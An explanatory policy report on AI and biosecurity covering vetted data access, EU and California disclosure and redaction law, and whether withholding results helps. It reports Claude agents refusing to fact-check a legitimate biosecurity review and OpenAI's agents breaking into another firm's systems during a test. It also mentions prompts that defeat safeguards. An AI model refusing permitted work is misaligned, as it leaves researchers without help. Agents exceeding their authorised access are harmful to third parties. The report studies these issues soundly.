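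Some existing programmes are openly selective. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which lets its models give more detailed answers on dual-use topics, is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. Institutions apply through their OpenAI account representative. This is a practical way to limit risk because OpenAI knows these customers and can hold them to a contract, but a scientist whose employer is not a customer has no obvious way to apply.

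One of Carter and Butchello's two replies is that the process can be flexible. Every level of their framework accepts a reasonable explanation in place of some of the usual evidence, and one interviewee wanted a human to make the decision instead of an automated check. This flexibility could help the public-health researcher, but it also makes it easier for a good liar to get access.

They also reply that openness does not guarantee access. A laboratory cannot use a free model if it lacks the computers to run it or the expertise to set it up. An API with a simple interface can reach more people than a download, as long as somebody else pays for the computing. This argument is strong for models at levels 1 and 2, which anyone could use through an API, but weaker for pathogen data in secure environments. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund the platform, with usage fees to support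 its running costs. A fee that an American university could easily afford could exclude a laboratory in a poorer country.

### Relying on one gatekeeper

If IBBIS rejects an application for the Paraphrase Project's data, the applicant can dispute the reasons only with IBBIS. The endowment and the succession plan protect against IBBIS running out of money or closing, but not against it becoming too strict, too lenient or slow. The Pathogen Data Board is the better design on this point, because scientists could appeal an unfavourable decision to an independent body.

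A government gatekeeper creates other problems. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they have the computers, lawyers and staff to host even very large models, but an American government platform might put off users and developers from other countries. One interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Records of who asked for which pathogen data would identify people who study politically unpopular subjects.

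*Know your scientist* (April 2026) proposes spreading the responsibility, with an approach banks developed to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their own scientists, and the organisation hosting a model would screen its outputs and watch for worrying patterns of use over time. No single committee would have to judge every applicant, and hosts could start without a new law. But an attacker would only need to fool the least careful institution, and a scientist without an institution would be worse off than at IBBIS.

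For a small collection of unusually sensitive data, a single gatekeeper is probably the best choice, because consistency matters more and the number of applicants should be manageable. To make its position easier to accept, IBBIS could let someone outside the organisation hear appeals. It could also publish annual totals of requests, approvals and refusals, along with typical waiting times, without helping an attacker.

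## What does the law require of AI developers?

Most of the practices described so far are voluntary. Legal duties to assess biological risk and report the results apply only to developers of the largest general-purpose models. As of December 2026, these duties come mainly from the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US federal government and the UK appear to have no equivalent.

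In Europe, a regulator receives almost the whole safety report and the public gets a summary. California also gives the public a summary, but its officials do not automatically receive the full version.

| | EU, for companies that signed the code of practice | California, for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Must outsiders test for biological risk? | Yes, with two exceptions | No |
| What must the developer publish? | Summaries of its safety framework and model report, if needed to assess or reduce the risk | Its safety framework, and a summary of its risk assessments and their results |
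| What may it redact? | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | Details it must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law |
| Who gets the unredacted version? | The EU's AI Office | Nobody automatically |

### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself and request changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

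The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to the most capable ones, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The Act leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission then focuses on whether the company follows the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

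In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but can choose another way to show that it does.

Under the safety chapter, every signatory has to assess whether its model could help someone carry out a biological attack. It must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who are financially independent of it and free to reach their own conclusions. A company is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. Biosecurity specialists are scarce, so companies may need the second exception fairly often. A company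 that uses it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The code's terms for outside evaluators are more generous than some that developers have offered. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations, and evaluators should have suitable access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. METR and SecureBio had less time for the tests described earlier, but those tests did not necessarily breach the code, because the 20 days are not a strict minimum.

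By the time a signatory releases a model, it must give the AI Office a full report. The report must include all relevant test results, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how people scored on the same tests, and why the company considers the risk acceptable. The company must also supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It may redact only what national security laws require it to. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version first.

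Developers would publish much of this information under STREAM, but under the code, signatories give it to the regulator. The public summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories do not have to mark what they removed or explain why. The code does not list information hazards as a separate ground for removal, although a company could leave hazardous details out of such a general summary.

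The code is stronger on research after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their riskiest models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. That exception is reasonable for biology, but the code does not specify who decides when it applies, so the company seems likely to make the first judgment about findings that may embarrass it.

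Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to documents is not enough, because companies still set their own criteria for what is safe and when to stop testing. The code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to justify their criteria to the AI Office and keep records of key decisions. But two companies can still set different criteria, and the public may not see either company's full explanation.

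### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained, or started training, a general model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The duties relevant to biology apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

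A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". An ordinary system card can contain these summaries, and the developer could lawfully report that no outsiders took part. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, an earlier draft would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits.

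A developer can still create a binding duty for itself through its framework, which must describe how it uses third parties. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If Anthropic or OpenAI promised outside biological testing in its framework, skipping the test could break the law. But the company could weaken the promise first, provided it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

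The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way this could happen is through expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer might use this exclusion to discount the risk from a model that repeats a textbook, but it would be a weak reason to discount the risk from a model that can work out why a particular experiment failed, because no textbook contains that answer.

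California's rules on redaction are clearer than the EU's. They explicitly allow redactions to protect public safety, so a developer can remove a pathogen's name or a dangerous prompt without claiming that it is a trade secret. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Readers can at least see that something was removed, which may not be clear from a European summary.

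Nobody has to check the redactions, which is a weakness in the law. Developers do not send the unredacted report to the state, although the attorney general could presumably seek it in an investigation. California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. It bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

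### New York, Washington and London

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought it closer to SB 53. They also define large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

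New York will require large developers to publish safety protocols. Its rules on outside testing and redaction will probably resemble California's, but some details may depend on New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department as having broad powers to make and enforce rules.

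There appears to be no federal statute requiring AI developers to test for biological risk, and the research policy of July 2026 does not cover most purely computational work. The White House has instead tried to limit state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot by itself repeal California's SB 53, but a federal law could override it.

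NIST's main guidance on the subject, AI 800-1, is voluntary, so a developer that ignores it breaks no federal rule. It does not require developers to hire outside testers, publish results or show officials an unredacted report. The second draft came out in January 2025, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until 15 March. There does not seem to be a final version.

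The UK relies on cooperation too. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release, but no AI statute requires a company to give it access or to publish the results. The institute's access and any redactions in the published results depend on what each developer agrees to.

### Why academic developers fall outside these rules

A university laboratory that builds a biological AI model almost certainly has no duties under these laws. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computation, but only if they are general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

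California's computing threshold is ten times higher. Its definition also requires a model to have broad training data, general outputs and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model that only predicts the effects of viral mutations would not meet these requirements, however much computing power it used. GEMME, which needs very little, would also fall below the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold but whose revenue is below $500 million has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses.

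SB 53 could still cover some specialised biology products, because it counts the computing power used for a model's original training as well as for later modifications. If a large company adapts a huge general model for drug discovery, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the result could count as a frontier model. Evo 2 would not, so the law does more about chatbots that might help novices than about specialist tools used by experts.

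Computing power also becomes a less reliable guide to a model's ability as training gets more efficient, because a developer can reach the same ability with fewer operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

### An invented example

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a general model with more than 10^26 operations. The company has signed the EU code and plans to sell the model in Europe and California. Two months before launch, its testers find that the model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a known biological weapon. This crosses a threshold in the company's own framework.

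The company does not have to announce the finding immediately. California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but biological misuse qualifies only if it causes actual harm, so an alarming test result would not count. If the finding formed part of an assessment of the company's internal use of the model, the company would report it privately to the state in its next regular summary. The AI Office should already know that the model exists, because developers must notify the Commission of models that reach the systemic-risk threshold. The code sets no separate deadline for telling the office about a dangerous result before launch.

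Under the code, the company may then release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable, with a margin for error. It could add filters or limit access to vetted customers, then assess the risk again. The new model is more dangerous than its predecessors, so the company cannot use the exception for similarly safe models and must look for outside evaluators. California requires only that the company follow its own framework.

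On launch day, the AI Office receives the report with the test scores, elicitation methods and sample answers. The company can send any hazardous answers through a secure channel. People in California can read a summary, which reports that the model crossed the threshold and describes how far outsiders were involved and how the company responded. The company can redact the pathogen's name and the testers' prompts for public safety, as long as it describes the redactions. It could publish the same summary in Europe.

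Hiding the result itself would be much harder to defend in California. The law requires a summary of the results, and a summary that mentioned the tests but left out the crossed threshold could be materially misleading. The company could still say very little about how far the model exceeded the threshold, much as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers allow.

If the company cancels the launch, the public may never find out. California requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, and giving outside testers access does not count as deployment. The EU report is due when the model goes on the market. Huxiu (虎嗅网) points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before that point, so it is unclear whether the Act applies to unreleased models. If staff kept using the model internally, California's emergency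 office might therefore learn more about it than EU regulators would.

### Enforcement so far

No public dispute over redactions in a biological evaluation seems to have arisen under either law. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. There is no sign yet of a fine.

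The AI Office may struggle to check every report closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They have to cover cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control as well as biology. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside AI companies, which would give officials a better view of the tests but require more specialists.

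California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's AI agents broke into another firm's systems during a cybersecurity test. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and made deceptive promises about safety. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified. The claims show that a state can challenge a company's safety statements under older and broader laws, although those Boone describes do not concern biology or redactions. The attorney general wants a court to change OpenAI's practices and take any profits from them, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

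Under California's SB 53, an outsider would find it hard to challenge a company's redactions. A scientist who suspected that a company had cited "public safety" to hide a badly run virology test would see only the company's description of what it removed. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and the attorney general does not routinely receive the redacted text either.

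## Does withholding results make people safer?

California and the EU both let developers keep hazardous details from the public. Whether this protects anyone depends on the detail. The case for withholding it rests on four premises:

- It would help attackers more than defenders.
- Attackers could not easily get it elsewhere.
- It will stay secret.
- Keeping it secret costs science little.

Withholding a result can make people safer even if it stays secret only for a while. Three months is enough if the developer can fix the flaw in two. But if attackers already have the detail, withholding it only slows down everyone else.

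### Who the details help

Smith and Sandbrink (2022), in *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, expect openness to improve most biological research, including defences against pandemics, but they worry about a small, dangerous part of that research. One example is an openly shared machine-learning model for improving an antibiotic-resistance gene, which in theory anyone with a computer could use. Another is a published protocol for engineering a virus, intended to help researchers from other backgrounds master the technique. Instructions like these are most valuable to people without practical experience, and specialists in vaccines or diagnostics usually have plenty of that experience.

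The objection to withholding results is that defenders often need the same details. Vaccine designers use the data on immune-evading mutations that worries Smith and Sandbrink. One specialist in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* says DNA suppliers have a similar problem. They can ask the government which sequences are dangerous, but it shares only some of those it is worried about. The specialist complains that the government treats the people who screen DNA orders "as if they're untrusted third parties".

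80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, published answers from 11 biosecurity experts without naming them, so that they could speak candidly. It chose people it trusted, so the answers show a range of opinion but not how common each view is.

The experts disagree about attention hazards. One points out that even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret in the early 1940s. This expert would discuss biological threats in public only when absolutely necessary. Another thinks exaggerated stories inspire attackers more than honest ones do. A weapon that someone could build in a garage in two months sounds exciting, while an honest account would describe years of expensive work and a good chance of getting caught. If the second expert is right, publishing evidence of how hard the work is could make people safer.

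The premise is most convincing for something like a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The developer needs it, and few other defenders do.

### What attackers can already find

Tests of a new model can produce information that exists nowhere else. Even when most of the facts are public, a paper can supply a missing link. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), an account of a workshop, reports one participant's view that if an earlier study showed how to get from A to B, and a new one shows how to get from B to C, reviewers should ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. A reviewer who judged only the new paper could miss that danger.

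The usual objection to withholding results is that attackers can find most things online. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al.) defines "marginal risk" as the risk an AI model adds beyond existing tools. It cites a RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100, both of which compared people using only the internet with people using the internet and a language model. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from AI. By the same reasoning, withholding a fact that anyone can find with a search engine does not make people safer.

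Peppin and colleagues cover models only up to early 2025. Their conclusion that available models posed no immediate risk is now out of date because of later results, including those of Zhang and colleagues.

Better AI models make it harder to tell whether withholding results makes people safer, because they help novices use published details but may also let attackers work out withheld ones.

### Whether the details stay secret

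A researcher who withholds a result can publish it later, but as one participant in the National Academies workshop said, "a decision to disseminate openly is something that can never be reversed". This is a good reason to wait when the danger is unclear, especially if a few weeks of outside review could resolve the uncertainty.

Waiting can also do permanent harm. If scientists publish a vaccine finding a year late, it can't help the people who fell ill in the meantime. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for a short delay with a date for reconsidering than for indefinite secrecy.

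Secrets are also hard to keep when many people can discover or publish the same thing. Smith and Sandbrink cite nuclear physics as a precedent for secrecy, because a 1946 US law restricted all information about nuclear weapons until officials declassified it. But participants in the National Academies workshop noted that biology requires much less infrastructure than nuclear technology, which lets many more people do the work.

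Authors can also choose the least strict outlet. In 2022, Smith and Sandbrink compared the policies of three preprint servers. bioRxiv and medRxiv both said they screened for dangerous material, but arXiv's description of its moderation did not mention safety or security. Smith and Sandbrink knew of at least one paper that bioRxiv had rejected over public-health concerns and that later appeared on arXiv. The servers may have changed their policies since then.

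### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone who knows a secret means well, somebody may publish it by mistake. Suppose that five groups discover the same dangerous result. Each wants to publish only if doing so would do more good than harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the result safe. A group therefore has a 90% chance of judging correctly, and the chance that at least one of the five publishes is:

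1 − 0.9⁵ = 1 − 0.59 = 0.41, or 41%

If ten groups each have a 10% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 65%. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, for N groups that each independently have a probability p of making the mistake.

The most optimistic of these groups in effect decides for all of them, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too optimistic, even if no group is reckless or biased. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to an auction, where the winner has often overestimated what the item is worth. The same thing can easily happen with AI evaluations, because anyone can test an open-weight model and several organisations may test the same commercial one.

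Consultation lowers the risk in two ways. The groups may correct a mistake by sharing their evidence before anyone acts on it. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. At least three of the five would then have to be wrong for the vote to go wrong, which has a probability of 0.9% if their judgments are independent. Even letting one group decide for everyone would reduce the risk to 10%.

Sometimes groups can't consult each other, because they don't know who else has the result or because telling the others would spread the hazard. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each group should then publish only if the benefits seem well above the harms. The more groups that are likely to have the result, the wider that margin should be.

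All of these figures change if the groups' judgments are correlated, for instance because the groups asked the same adviser. In the table, each group still has a 10% chance of being wrong. The middle column assumes that the five groups share one judgment in half of cases and judge independently in the other half.

| Who decides | Independent judgments | Shared judgment in half of cases | Always a shared judgment |
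|---|---|---|---|
| Each group alone | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 5% | 10% |

When groups' judgments are correlated, a mistaken publication is less likely if each group acts alone, but a vote among them is also less useful. Biosecurity is a small field in which several companies rely on the same specialists, so agreement among five companies may add little to the opinion of one.

The same calculation applies to papers withheld by mistake. If five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking a useful paper is dangerous, and any of them can block it, the chance that at least one does is again 41%. The review of Microsoft's pilot project had this problem, and Smith and Sandbrink's proposal for preprint servers could have it too. They suggest that if one server flags a paper, the others could agree not to post it until it has had appropriate peer review. This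 would stop authors from taking a flagged paper to another server, but it would also let the most cautious server delay a paper everywhere.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that history seems to favour people who act alone. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that a vote could include outsiders. Outsiders would be especially necessary for AI companies, because a vote among the companies on whether to publish a finding that embarrasses all of them would hardly be neutral.

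### What secrecy costs science

Smith and Sandbrink think the drawbacks of withholding results can be small if researchers restrict only the dangerous part of their work. Peer reviewers could see the withheld material, and other scientists could check the analysis on simulated or redacted data, or get the original data through managed access. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* likewise recommends redacting or delaying specific details instead of blanket restrictions.

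Several experts in the 80,000 Hours interviews think withholding information already does too much harm. One suspects that people's threat models contain severe mistakes, but can't point to any because the people who hold the information won't share enough of it. The same expert says that a few people have used concern about information hazards to gain a lot of influence, and that they make too many errors on other subjects to deserve so much trust. The mistaken claim about botulinum toxin H is one error that few outsiders could check.

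Secrecy also limits who can help. Another expert had trouble defining the problem when starting out in biosecurity because colleagues were unwilling to describe it. This expert doubts that a small group of people with similar backgrounds will solve it well. The judgments of such a group would also tend to be correlated. A third expert publicised the risks raised by the laboratory synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, because governments can't fix a vulnerability they don't know about.

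Peppin and colleagues' account of the research shows how difficult it is to draw conclusions from evidence that is hard to inspect. They found four studies that tested whether language models help people gather information or plan for a biological attack. The earliest had about a dozen students and no comparison group that used only the internet. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not specify the number of participants or their expertise. Peppin and colleagues say it is unclear whether this result was statistically significant, yet elsewhere they count it among the studies that found no significant increase in risk. Three of the four studies involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, so a flaw in its approach could have affected all three.

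Peppin and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. Weak evidence can't establish that models are safe either, and they say it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk. Hong and colleagues have since addressed part of their complaint with a laboratory trial. The broader point still applies to sample sizes, participants' expertise and statistical tests, which developers can publish without helping an attacker.

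Without shared norms, researchers are more likely to withhold too much or too little. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience called for "more formal norms" on what counts as a significant information hazard. He explained that experts can't settle the question by experiment, because nobody can make a suspicious protein in the laboratory to see whether it would be a good weapon. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, said its outside reviewers had agreed fairly easily. He thought this might be because the company had asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. Reviewers given that instruction, however, could overlook a danger that will appear when the next model comes out.

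Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted openness by default, with controlled access only for "very, very specific needs". This default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to withhold something but doesn't specify what they have to prove, so the workshop's participants would still need the norms that Diggans asked for.

### AlphaFold 3: security or business?

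Companies can also have commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders may struggle to tell which reason is the real one. AlphaFold 3 is the clearest example. When *Nature* published the paper on 8 May 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs withheld the code and the weights. They provided pseudocode, which describes a program's steps but won't run on a computer, and a free website for non-commercial use. According to GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, the site allowed 10 requests a day at first and 20 later. Users had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they couldn't test a new drug candidate.

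Ten scientists objected in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues), which more than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May. They complained that nobody could check one of the AlphaFold3 paper's central claims, about how proteins interact with new drug-like molecules. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and never received the code despite repeated requests. He told GEN that he had warned the editors against publishing without it, and that they gave him no chance to review the revised version.

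Wankowicz and colleagues accept that companies may profit from their inventions, but they object to a company receiving the prestige of a scientific publication while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University, described a "seemingly double standard" to GEN, since *Nature* expects academics to provide their code.

*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said that the journal weighs many factors when deciding whether code must be available, including "the potential implications for biosecurity" (Retraction Watch, *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein*, 2024). She was describing the journal's general approach and did not say that biosecurity decided the case of the DeepMind paper. A later *Nature* editorial gave a different reason, arguing that journals should work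 with private companies, which fund much of the world's research, so that their scientists submit it for peer review.

Google DeepMind gave a commercial reason for limiting access to AlphaFold 3. Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of research, said the company had to make the model accessible without "compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery" (quoted in Johnson, 2024, *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*). Johnson, a doctoral student who had signed the open letter, could not find any statement in which DeepMind named biosecurity as a reason.

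In *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes* (Kahn, 2024), John Jumper, who led AlphaFold's development, said that the two companies had consulted experts and concluded that the model's benefits far outweighed any added risk of bioweapons. That conclusion supports releasing AlphaFold 3, although the companies may have reached a different conclusion about releasing the weights. Google DeepMind had been more explicit about AlphaMissense, publishing the code but withholding the weights on safety grounds.

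Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and weights for academic use on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). This kept its promise to do so within six months. Anyone can download the code, and its licence now permits commercial use, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* page. Scientists must apply for the weights, and Google decides "at its sole discretion".

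The conditions on access to the AlphaFold 3 weights mostly protect commercial interests. Google DeepMind's request form limits the weights to non-commercial organisations and forbids using the model's predictions to train a similar one. A university laboratory can therefore apply even if its security is poor, but a drug company with excellent security cannot. Some conditions could serve either commercial or security purposes, such as the ban on sharing the weights outside the recipient's organisation and the unique identifier in each copy, which could help Google trace a leak. The clearest security measure was the website's block on a small number of viral sequences.

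If AlphaFold 3 had been dangerous, keeping it closed would not have helped for long. By February 2026, similar models had nearly matched its performance, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. By then, Isomorphic had announced a more powerful successor, IsoDDE, and had no plans to explain how it worked. AlQuraishi considered it a major advance but could only guess at the details, as scientists had with AlphaFold 3.

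A company is entitled to trade secrets, but security and commerce justify different restrictions. If a model is too dangerous for unvetted users, the company should vet paying customers too. A security restriction also loses its purpose once equivalent models are public, while a commercial one can last as long as it makes money. Smith and Sandbrink warned in 2022 that researchers with fabricated or badly documented data might invent security concerns to avoid sharing it. Journals could make this harder by requiring authors to give a reason for each item they withhold, and by asking an independent specialist to check any claim about security.

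### What caution costs defenders

At the National Academies workshop, Diggans also warned that vague or excessive caution can hold back research that would lead to countermeasures. Sofroniew said that leaving viral sequences out of ESM3 had made it less useful to scientists developing vaccines, and that EvolutionaryScale would reconsider the choice for future models.

AI safeguards can have a similar effect on people who study biosecurity. Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes giving a group of Claude agents a review of the field and the papers it cited, and asking them to verify every claim and statistic. This worked well at first, but the review discussed subjects such as red-teaming and evading DNA screening, and nearly every model Turner tried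 ended up refusing. Turner eventually gave up and checked the manuscript by hand.

Turner's account is one person's and doesn't count the refusals, but it is consistent with the frequent refusals of legitimate biology that Wintermute and colleagues found. The safeguards blocked help with fact-checking, so a paper about biological risk may reach readers with more errors. Vetted access for biosecurity researchers might have prevented this, but Turner would have needed it from each model's developer.

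### Is "dual use" the right question?

In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis object to making dual use the main way of thinking about biological AI. They accept that people could misuse the technology and want developers to test for this. But they argue that the dual-use label makes policy reactive, with officials trying to reduce the worst risks while losing as few benefits as possible, but perhaps doing little to produce those benefits. Lu and Lewis want governments to fund work that markets neglect, such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases, and to look for areas where AI could help people sooner.

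The four premises share a bias, because the benefits of science appear in them only as something secrecy might delay. A committee could work through all four without asking what a finding might make possible if someone funded the next experiment.

Lu and Lewis are writing about government policy, though, and a larger budget for antibiotics doesn't help a researcher decide whether to publish a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The researcher still has to compare the harm with the benefit. Their proposal most relevant to publication is centralised testing of what biological AI models can do, which they expect would take some of the burden off developers. Fewer small groups might also have to write their own hazardous test questions and decide alone how much to publish.
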